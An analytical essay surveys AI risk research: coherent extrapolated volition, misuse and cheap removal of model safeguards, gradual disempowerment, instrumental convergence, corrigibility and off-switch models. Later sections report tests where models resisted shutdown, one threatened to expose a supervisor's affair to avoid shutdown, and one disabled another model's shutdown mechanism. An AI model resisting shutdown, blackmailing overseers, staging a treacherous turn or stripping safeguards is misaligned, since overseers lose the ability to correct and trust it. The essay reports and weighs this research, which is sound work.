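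The online essay *CEV* argues that agreement gets harder to find the further one extrapolates, and suggests working out what people jointly want before trying to improve on it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, recommends that the AI leave alone whatever people would not agree on. For example, the AI would protect people from extinction but let them choose their own pizza toppings. This gives people back a good deal of control, though not equally. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, the strong conviction of 10 per cent of humanity can outweigh a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent, and some of the 60 per cent might reasonably feel overruled.

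Present people could also keep a veto. In the 2004 version, the AI calls a programmer or shuts itself down if it finds humanity's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate. Yudkowsky has also considered a veto over the whole process that would give its holder no control of the details. This is much less dangerous than the power to give orders, because a malicious holder couldn't order a massacre, though they could still block a cure for cancer or demand a bribe to allow it.

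A veto has drawbacks, though. Arbital acknowledges that CEV was meant to avoid tempting its programmers to take over the future, and that letting them check the results may bring the temptation back. They could keep rejecting results until they got one that suited them. A superintelligence might also persuade the veto holders to approve a result. The veto also works only if the AI accepts it, and the next section covers why it might not.

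Arbital reserves CEV for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated goal, and recommends limited tasks for the first superintelligence. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered his 2004 essay on CEV obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. Yampolskiy has a good case against an AI that adopts values far from people's current ones and imposes them without asking, but not against every AI that sometimes knows better than its user.

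### Obeying the wrong person

An AI that does exactly what it is told is as dangerous as whoever gives the orders. Yampolskiy argues that if malicious people can't control the AI, then neither can the rest of us, and if they can, it isn't safe. He also quotes an argument that proving an AI safe would not be enough to protect people, because anyone who obtained the program could remove its safeguards and distribute the altered version so widely that nobody could recall it.

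The dilemma leaves out intermediate arrangements. Suppose an AI takes dangerous actions only when three officials all approve, and each official has an independent 1 per cent chance of being malicious. The chance that all three are malicious is one in a million. The real chance would be higher if one ruler appointed all three, and honest officials can approve a bad plan, so the arrangement doesn't guarantee control. Still, it lets honest people direct the AI without giving any one malicious person control of it. It doesn't protect against the altered copy, which acts without the officials' approval.

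In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it confers, whether people or machines wield it. In his example, a member of a doomsday cult asks for help making a pandemic virus. Aum Shinrikyo, a real doomsday cult in Japan, attracted more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training. Its attacks killed dozens, and police found that it had enough sarin to kill over four million people. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence that most have lacked.

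Developers train their models to refuse these requests, but Nielsen doubts that refusal will last. Understanding the world is a single, well-defined goal, whereas safeguards depend on people agreeing about what to forbid, and armies and open-source developers will forbid different things. Safeguards can also be cheap to remove. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars on further training to make an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

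Nielsen calls it a "control fallacy" to confuse control over a superintelligence with safety from it. He also argues that much alignment research increases the danger by making AI easier to sell. Training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety, made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped start the race towards superintelligence. He argues that if AI provides far more destructive power than people have now, civilisation is in trouble whether or not people control the AI. Some readers took him to mean that rogue AI won't happen, or that misuse is the real worry, but he rejects both readings.

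His case depends on the existence of a "recipe for ruin", his term for a cheap technology that could kill nearly everyone, and on defences falling behind. He acknowledges that nobody knows of such a recipe. He thinks the best reply is that institutions will use AI to help them restrict laboratory equipment, screen orders for genetic material and track down the few people who want a catastrophe. He expects this to work for a while. He also notes that if people in 5000 BCE had been told that individuals would one day have 1,000 times their destructive power, they would have predicted ruin, which better laws and institutions helped to prevent. But he thinks it foolish to assume that governance will improve fast enough again.

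Nielsen is right that control isn't the same as safety. Even if no recipe for ruin exists, an obedient superintelligence would still serve a tyrant. His claim that alignment research does more harm than good is much less certain. He grants that the research reduces some risks, and nobody has measured whether it speeds up AI development enough to outweigh that benefit.

### How people could drift into delegation

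People might end up under delegated control without choosing it. Yampolskiy quotes an early statement of this idea by Theodore Kaczynski, who murdered three people to publicise his views on technology. Kaczynski thought people would come to depend on machines' decisions until turning the machines off "would amount to suicide", without either handing power to the machines or having it seized from them.

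*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought to function, so they have to meet people's needs to some extent. If AI does that work instead, the systems no longer need people, and people have less influence over them.

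In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because they work. If AI works better and more cheaply, people lose their wages, and companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. The shift can begin before AI can do the work, because people have less reason to learn a skill that they expect AI to take over. In one model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete, so rising wages would be a poor guide to what comes next.

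Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas can spread even if they harm the people who hold them, but a community that adopts ruinous ideas tends to fail, and the ideas fail with it. This safeguard would no longer apply if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

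States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have the same effect. Soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but an obedient automated force would carry it out.

These changes could reinforce one another. A government might replace lost wages with a public income, but its citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this can happen while every AI follows its own instructions. The coffee company's AI obeys the head of the company, a supplier's AI obeys the supplier and a ministry's AI obeys the minister. Nobody tells any of them to reduce human influence, yet together they may leave humanity as a whole with very little.

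### Would everyone lose power?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts that wages may vanish but points out that people would still own the companies, land and machines. AI systems could invest for their owners without owning anything themselves. Most people have little capital, so he expects wealth and power to become concentrated in a few hands, but he doesn't see why those few would lose power too. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming, and there are few enough leaders to reach an agreement. He guesses that if researchers had solved alignment, everyone losing power would be about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

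Defenders of the drift argument reply that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. An AI that serves a ministry may likewise serve the ministry's interests rather than the minister's. They add that investors depend on the state to protect their property, and people who lose their savings when there are no jobs have nothing to fall back on. The comparison with the King is imperfect because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a drift.

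For most people, this dispute may matter less than it seems, because they would lose their influence either way. It matters a great deal for the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, and on that claim Davidson makes the stronger case if alignment is good. He is less confident if alignment is only fair. He sketches a world with about 20 leading AI companies in which people prefer AIs that flatter them and come to accept AIs pursuing their own goals. Those who object use AI less, so their share of the economy shrinks. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected.

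Losing influence is also different from living badly. A comment on *the argument for near term human disempowerment through ai* complains that "disempowerment" can mean either a tiny share of a rich world's income or lasting poverty and oppression. If the world economy grew 200-fold while people's share of its income fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, they would still be twice as rich as before. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call the first outcome relative disempowerment and the second absolute, and they regard even the first as an enormous loss because people could no longer choose their future. Davidson disagrees. He thinks that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake *not* to hand decisions to an aligned AI. (The loss of purpose that might follow is the subject of a later section.)

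He also expects a gradual problem to give people time to respond. Jedlička (2026) develops this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues count the feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance. He cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology creates options but people decide whether to take them. Jedlička expects serious social conflict even before very advanced AI arrives, because people will react to what they think is coming.

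This is a fair criticism of any forecast of smooth decline. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that automated surveillance and policing could defeat it. Conflict might also frighten a government into automating its police sooner. Jedlička shows that drift isn't inevitable, but not that people would stop it in time.

Because no single AI causes the drift, making each one safer would not be enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as an unintentional risk involving many agents, and says much of the remedy lies in how society adopts AI and meets people's basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones and taxing AI revenue. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies gain more by evading costlier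 limits, and countries that adopt limits may fall behind others.

They also propose giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests at machine speed, and Davidson has a similar idea for politics. A delegate could help someone who lacks the time and knowledge to follow a complicated law. But its designers would have to decide what it should do when she asks it to support a policy that would hurt her.

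## Why a capable agent might resist correction

People can switch off a car or a trading program because neither does anything to prevent it. The power to switch off an agent is of little use if the agent resists. The usual argument that a capable agent might resist is based on its goals, and does not assume that it fears death or resents its owners.

### Any goal with any intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

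Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a very intelligent machine could still want to count sand. It could know that people find its project absurd, and use that to predict when they will try to stop it, without caring any less about sand. Even if some moral truths would motivate any fully rational being, a machine might plan superbly but lack the ability to grasp them. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

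The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, is plausible. It gives us reason to doubt that a machine will become kind just by becoming more intelligent. But the thesis only concerns which minds are possible, so we can't infer from it which goals the machines people actually build will have. A strong chess program that tries to lose is also possible, but that is no reason to expect people to build one.

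### Why most goals favour staying on

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it will play no more chess, so allowing that would be terrible by its own standard. Omohundro expected a sufficiently powerful version to resist, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, although nobody had programmed it to do so. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the lecture, describes such tendencies as present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves open whether engineers could counteract them. Omohundro doubted that simple barriers would be enough, because a machine locked out of its own code might build another machine to run the improved version.

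Bostrom generalised the idea as instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, because those means help with almost any goal. They include surviving and keeping the same goals. If people turned the sand-counter into a stamp collector, it would stop counting sand, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same goals is in a sense a more basic motive than survival. If people deleted one of ten copies of the sand-counter, the other nine would keep counting sand, but if they retrained all ten to collect stamps, none would.

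The same reasoning gives an agent a motive to pass safety tests. Suppose the sand-counter learns that its programmers meant it to protect beaches. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that learning this doesn't change the agent's goal. Its best strategy might be to protect beaches while the programmers can still correct it, then go back to counting sand once they can't. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn".

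*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the claim that rational agents would protect their goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has, because it is still pursuing the goal before the change and no longer has that goal afterwards. This may be right about what rationality requires, but a machine that chooses between plans by predicting how much sand it will count would still give a low score to any plan that includes its own retraining. Bostrom himself allows for exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

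### Counting the goals that favour shutdown

These examples involve hand-picked goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what holds for most goals. It represents a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, and studies the behaviour that would earn the most reward.

Suppose an agent can either let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we draw a reward for each outcome at random from the same distribution, all four are equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best three times in four. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, it would be best 99 times in 100.

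The general proof works by rearranging rewards, so it doesn't depend on any particular distribution. For example, rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these give the 10 to shutdown, and 18 give it to an outcome that requires staying on. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's score.

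Turner and colleagues infer that an agent of this kind would generally prevent people from deactivating it if it could. The result has limits, most of which they acknowledge. It applies to perfectly optimal behaviour in simplified worlds with finitely many states, and the part about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cared only about its next step would gain nothing from keeping later options open by surviving. Designers also try to choose good rewards instead of drawing them at random.

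In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts the assumption that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random, but still finds less convergence than Bostrom does. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. In any single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other, even if one preserves Sia and the other destroys her. When she has more than two options, he finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. He also finds biases towards keeping her present desires and towards having more choices later, but none towards survival or resources as such.

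The bias towards having more choices explains the case with four outcomes. Staying on is better three times in four only because the agent can pick the best of the three remaining outcomes. If the outcome were random instead, the agent would compare shutdown with the average of the other three, and shutdown would be better half the time, assuming the distribution of rewards is symmetrical. An agent that expects people to go on making its decisions would therefore have less of this incentive to survive than one that expects to make its own.

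Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what it would pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. If Sia's only desire is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to amass resources would delay the milk. The philosopher David Thorstad draws a similar distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an AI might want power, but not enough to destroy humanity for it. A state can seek power without destroying all its rivals, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people abroad.

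Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. That seems right if goals are random, but developers don't leave them to chance.

### What training does to goals

Gallow notes that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to account for training in a 2023 theorem. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that they assume an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced perfect behaviour in training. On this assumption, training puts no limits on the rewards for states the agent never visited. The counting argument therefore applies again in new situations, and the agent will usually avoid shutdown.

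Thorstad rejects the assumption. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an unattended albino snake, even if it has never seen one, because it has learned what theft is. AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a related objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). There are far more ways for a neural network to fit its training data and fail on new data than to succeed on both. Trained networks often succeed on both anyway, so counting these possibilities is a poor guide to what training produces.

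In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training selects for behaviour, and that different goals can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change. Their argument doesn't require goals to be random. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with sweeteners containing almost no energy. Soares and colleagues give a smaller example from engineering. In 2002, two researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers.

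In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Belrose and Pope reply that evolution is the wrong comparison. Evolution had no direct control over what each brain learned, while developers can adjust every number in a network in response to its behaviour. They can also copy the network, test it in thousands of situations and try again. Societies have much cruder tools for shaping people, yet most people grow up accepting their society's basic norms.

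Training shapes much of a model's behaviour. In 2012, Bostrom expected a goal like counting sand to be easier to build than anything resembling human values, but language models have since learned human concepts, including moral ones, from human writing. However, a model can learn what people want without adopting it as a goal, and developers can reward only what they can detect. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic learned to give wrong answers that its judge accepted. Some models have become broadly malicious after narrow training, as the next section describes.

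Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have good support for their claim that training doesn't reliably produce exactly the goals developers intend. They need a further argument to show that the errors would be fatal, since a goal can differ from the intended one without threatening human survival. Belrose and Pope can't cite any test of the most important situation, in which an AI really could defeat an attempt to correct it, because developers can only simulate that situation.

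### Making an agent that accepts correction

Developers who can't be sure of an agent's goals can try to build it so that it lets them fix their mistakes. Soares and colleagues call such an agent corrigible. It tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, and it doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault, and any new agents it builds are corrigible too. Nayebi (2026) says this target is attractive because nobody has to specify all of human values first.

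A shutdown button illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the coffee company's agent scores 100 points if it keeps running, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button. If someone does, the agent receives S points for shutting down. The agent can leave the button alone, block it to lower the chance of a press to 10 per cent, or provoke someone into pressing it, raising the chance to 90 per cent. Blocking and provoking each take effort, so the agent scores only 95 if it then keeps running. Its average scores are as follows.

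| Points for shutting down (S) | Leave the button alone | Block it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

Suppose an agent gets a score of S if someone presses its shutdown button. If S is too low, the agent does best by blocking the button. If S is too high, it does best by getting people to switch it off, perhaps by doing something alarming. It leaves the button alone when S matches what it would score by carrying on. Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this and note that the agent may have to be indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. But an indifferent agent has no reason to repair a broken button or to make sure its successors have one. In 2015, the researchers knew of no design that met all their requirements.

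They also doubted that penalties would work. If an agent gains by misleading its programmers, penalizing deception gives it a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread instead of redesigning the toaster.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes that machines should start out uncertain about what people want, which would give them a different reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two other colleagues, models this idea. In the model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off.

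Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 to her on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she always knows whether the action is good or bad, she will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. A robot that wants what is best for her but isn't sure what that is should therefore let her decide whether to switch it off.

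But people make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10e. When e is 0.2, waiting is worth 4, which is still better than acting at once. When e is 0.4, it is worth 2, the same as acting at once. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring her.

In this version of the game, the robot should defer to the human only if she is less likely to be wrong than it would be by acting. If it becomes 99 per cent sure that the action is good, it should defer only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to control a superintelligence this way, since it would often know more than its overseers.

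Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is fallible, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences, though this uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

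Uncertainty also fails to help if the designers tell the robot to learn the wrong thing. In an example from Soares and colleagues, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting it to stop if they say they are dissatisfied. The agent is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it has a reason to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

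### Thornley's theorem and his way out

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley published a theorem suggesting that the difficulty is quite general. In the set-up, as Thorstad describes it, an agent can try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or press it. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, that it plans by working backwards from its later choices, and that it cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards.

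Thorstad objects that this leaves out the effect of asking the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on could do harm, so it may change what the agent expects. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also distinguish between tampering before anyone has asked it to stop and tampering afterwards. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but would rather drop it once Thorstad tells him to. The dog sometimes disobeys, but not in ways that endanger Thorstad. This fairly describes a well-trained agent, but it assumes that training has made the agent care about people's wishes, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

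Thornley proposes giving the agent preferences only between futures of the same length, a condition he calls POST (for "preferences only between same-length trajectories"). The coffee company's agent would prefer the more profitable of two futures in which it runs for a year. But it would have no preference between running for a year and shutting down tomorrow, however profitable the year would be. This removes its reason to interfere with the button.

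In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested a training method for such agents in simple grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game longer. The method trains the agent to collect as many coins as it can in whatever time it has, and to choose short and long games equally often. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly, though a grid world is far simpler than a company.

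Thorstad argues that such agents sacrifice too much performance. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent collects 100, while an agent that picks the length at random averages 50.5. The loss can grow without limit as the long game's reward increases. The coffee company's agent might also fail to renew the contract for the server it runs on, even if everyone wanted the agent to keep running. The company could renew the contract itself, and much of the proposal's appeal is that it leaves such decisions to people. How much performance is worth giving up depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without the proposal.

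### What models do when people try to shut them down

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave 13 leading models a set of mathematics problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

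Sources disagree about how often Grok 4 resisted shutdown under the strictest instruction, which said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad puts the rate at 2 per cent, while Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that it rose from 93 to 97 per cent. The conflict matters because Thorstad attributes most of the remaining resistance to this one model, and the two figures give very different impressions of how easily a clear instruction can stop it.

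Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* argues that unclear instructions explained the resistance. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and found a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task. When they made it explicit that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished. Thorstad reports that it also disappeared in three leading models when the researchers explained how to comply, and again when they gave a reason for the shutdown, which was that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

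This is good evidence against a general survival instinct, since a model with one should have resisted more when told it would be wiped. It is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which does not require such an instinct. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its math problems has the same kind of reason as Omohundro's chess robot. Unlike the robot, these models also took the instruction to stop into account, and they followed it once told that it had priority. For models like these, clear instructions may be enough, and writing them is much easier than solving the general problem of corrigibility.

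Anthropic reported a more alarming case in 2025. In a test, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that models sometimes resorted to blackmail when threatened only with replacement, and that explicit safety warnings didn't eliminate the behaviour. In a follow-up described in the post, models always complied with shutdown in simple scenarios, as long as the instructions contained no conflicting goals. That condition is hard to meet in real jobs, where goals often conflict.

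A 2026 study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models, and unclear instructions are a less convincing explanation for its results. In 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model with which it had a friendly history, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). A Google DeepMind team had found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal, and that business users almost never stress it. But Song, one of the researchers on the 2026 study, told Fortune that her team's prompts didn't stress it either.

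Instrumental convergence doesn't clearly explain the result either, because it isn't obvious how saving another model would help with a task. The models may have been imitating the loyalty in human writing. If so, this kind of resistance comes from the training data, and the theorems about rational agents are little help in predicting how common it will be.

Thorstad points out that Palisade's test involved no significant harm, and a model might be more willing to stop if people warned it of a catastrophe. OpenAI was also able to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But a high rate of compliance is also hard to interpret, because a model that accepts correction would get the same score as one that complies only because it expects resistance to fail. The Google DeepMind researchers could look for the difference in Gemini's written reasoning, but this method will work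 less well if newer models' reasoning becomes harder to monitor, as OpenAI says has happened with its own models.

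## How loss of control could cause suffering on a vast scale

If an agent did permanently resist correction, what happened to everyone else would depend on its goals. Most writing on AI risk treats human extinction as the worst possible result. Yampolskiy objects that this ignores suffering risks and superintelligent systems that somebody has deliberately made malevolent. Researchers have described several routes to suffering on a vast scale, including some that require somebody to keep control of a superintelligence rather than lose it.

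### Fates worse than extinction

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) starts from the common belief that some fates are worse than death. In a survey it cites, most of the seriously ill hospital patients surveyed rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than dying. The patients were mostly judging conditions they hadn't experienced, but some people do choose euthanasia where it is legal. If a person's life can be worse than death, a civilisation's future could also be worse than extinction.

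Sotala and Gloor distinguish three bad outcomes. An "astronomical" suffering outcome can occur even if 99 per cent of future beings are happy. If 1,000 times as many beings live in the future as have ever lived on Earth, and the other 1 per cent live in torment, the tormented would outnumber everyone who has ever lived by ten to one. In a "net" suffering outcome, miserable lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time. In a "pan-generational" one, they outnumber happy lives over the whole of history, so later generations never make up for the misery of earlier ones. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept either of the first two in exchange for a much happier future, but never the third.

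Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) argues that preventing such outcomes should be a priority. Rozas's *Review of the book* (2023) mostly agrees but objects to Baumann's definition of a suffering risk, which counts total suffering. If people filled the galaxy with wonderful lives that each included a few minutes of mild discomfort, the total discomfort would be astronomical, yet hardly anyone would call this a catastrophe. Sotala and Gloor avoid the problem by requiring the suffering to be severe.

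The Earth is too small for suffering on this scale, so the argument depends on beings spreading into space or on artificial minds that are easy to copy. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that one star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. These figures are speculative, but in populations that large, even a small fraction of miserable lives could mean a vast amount of suffering.

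The victims could be people, animals or digital minds, if such minds can feel. Wild animals make up the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth, and settlers who recreated Earth's ecosystems on other planets would take hunger, disease and predators with them. Human extinction wouldn't necessarily protect animals or digital minds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that futures without humans could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain.

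### Suffering as a by-product

In *A typology of s-risks* (2018), Baumann calls a suffering risk "incidental" if an agent causes the suffering while pursuing something else. The agent may be indifferent to the suffering, or it may prefer a painless method but not enough to give up something else for it. His main example is factory farming, where animals suffer because miserable conditions are the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat, not because farmers want them to suffer.

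A superintelligence might create workers that suffer. Suppose it designs a billion robots to build as many solar collectors as possible. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and Sotala and Gloor suggest that it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that cared only about solar collectors would have no reason to spare the robots pain.

The workers might also have little pleasure to balance the pain. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions trigger specific responses, as when fear makes an animal flee, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. A superintelligence that gave its workers everything they needed for their tasks might still have a use for fear but no reason to make them playful.

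Suffering could also occur in simulations. A much more capable version of the coffee company's agent might test a new cancellation page on a million simulated customers. The test would harm nobody if each customer were a row of probabilities, but Bostrom worries that a superintelligence could simulate people in enough detail that they are conscious, then experiment on them and delete them. He calls this "mind crime". An AI that simulated the evolution of life, perhaps to estimate how common other civilisations are, could also recreate a great deal of animal suffering.

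An AI with fairly good values might also cause vast suffering. If it cared only about humans, it would ignore the suffering of anything else. A classical utilitarian AI might tolerate suffering robots in order to settle space sooner. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for every second of delay. Spending one extra day to design robots that don't suffer would therefore lose about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ potential lives, and the AI might well decide that the robots' suffering was the smaller loss.

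The argument is weakest where it assumes that sentient workers or simulations would be the most efficient option. Unlike evolution, which could only modify existing animals, a superintelligence could design its workers from scratch. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds guided by differences in pleasure that never feel pain. Efficiency can also reduce suffering. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by Ben West that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Machines reduced the demand for forced labour, and meat grown from cells could do the same for factory farming.

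Competition between many AIs could also cause suffering. Bostrom imagines an economy of digital workers in which anxious minds are more productive than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on the most productive minds also happening to be happy. Nobody knows whether they would be, because such minds don't exist.

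### Whether digital minds could suffer

The by-product route relies heavily on the assumption that a program can suffer, which nobody has shown. Researchers have no agreed theory of what makes a brain conscious, so they have no reliable test for consciousness in a machine. We infer that other mammals feel pain partly because they have a shared ancestry with us and similar nervous systems, and a program has neither. A language model writing "I am in pain" is little evidence that it suffers, because it learned from human writing, which contains many such sentences.

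The number of victims depends on what a system needs in order to suffer. If simple learning systems can suffer, an indifferent superintelligence might create vast numbers of them without treating them as minds. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as Metzinger has suggested, it would be rarer and easier to avoid. Metzinger has called for a ban on research that is intended to create artificial consciousness or is known to risk creating it.

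Doubt about digital sentience reduces the expected harm, but perhaps not by much. If there is a 10 per cent chance that programs can suffer, the expected number of victims falls from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴. Someone who puts the chance at one in a trillion trillion would expect only ten victims, and no experiment could settle which estimate is right. The doubt also doesn't affect every route equally. A tyrant could torture living people whether or not programs can feel, although there would be far fewer victims.

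The possibility that AI systems can feel can be an argument for building them as well as against it. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. If AI systems can suffer, controlling them could also do harm, because developers keep them safe partly by deceiving them in tests, retraining them and deleting them.

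### Threats between powerful agents

An agent might create suffering deliberately to force another agent to give way. Suppose two superintelligences, A and B, want the same resources, and B cares about suffering. A threatens to create a billion tormented minds unless B backs down. The threat would be pointless if B didn't care, so caring about suffering makes an AI easier to blackmail.

Suppose B's concession is worth 10 units to A, and A would lose 1 unit by carrying out the threat. If B gives in with probability p, and A always carries out a threat that fails, A gains 10p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 1/11. To deter threats, B would have to refuse more than ten times in eleven, and A would have to know this. If A underestimated how often B would refuse and made threats anyway, each refusal would lead to the suffering B wanted to prevent.

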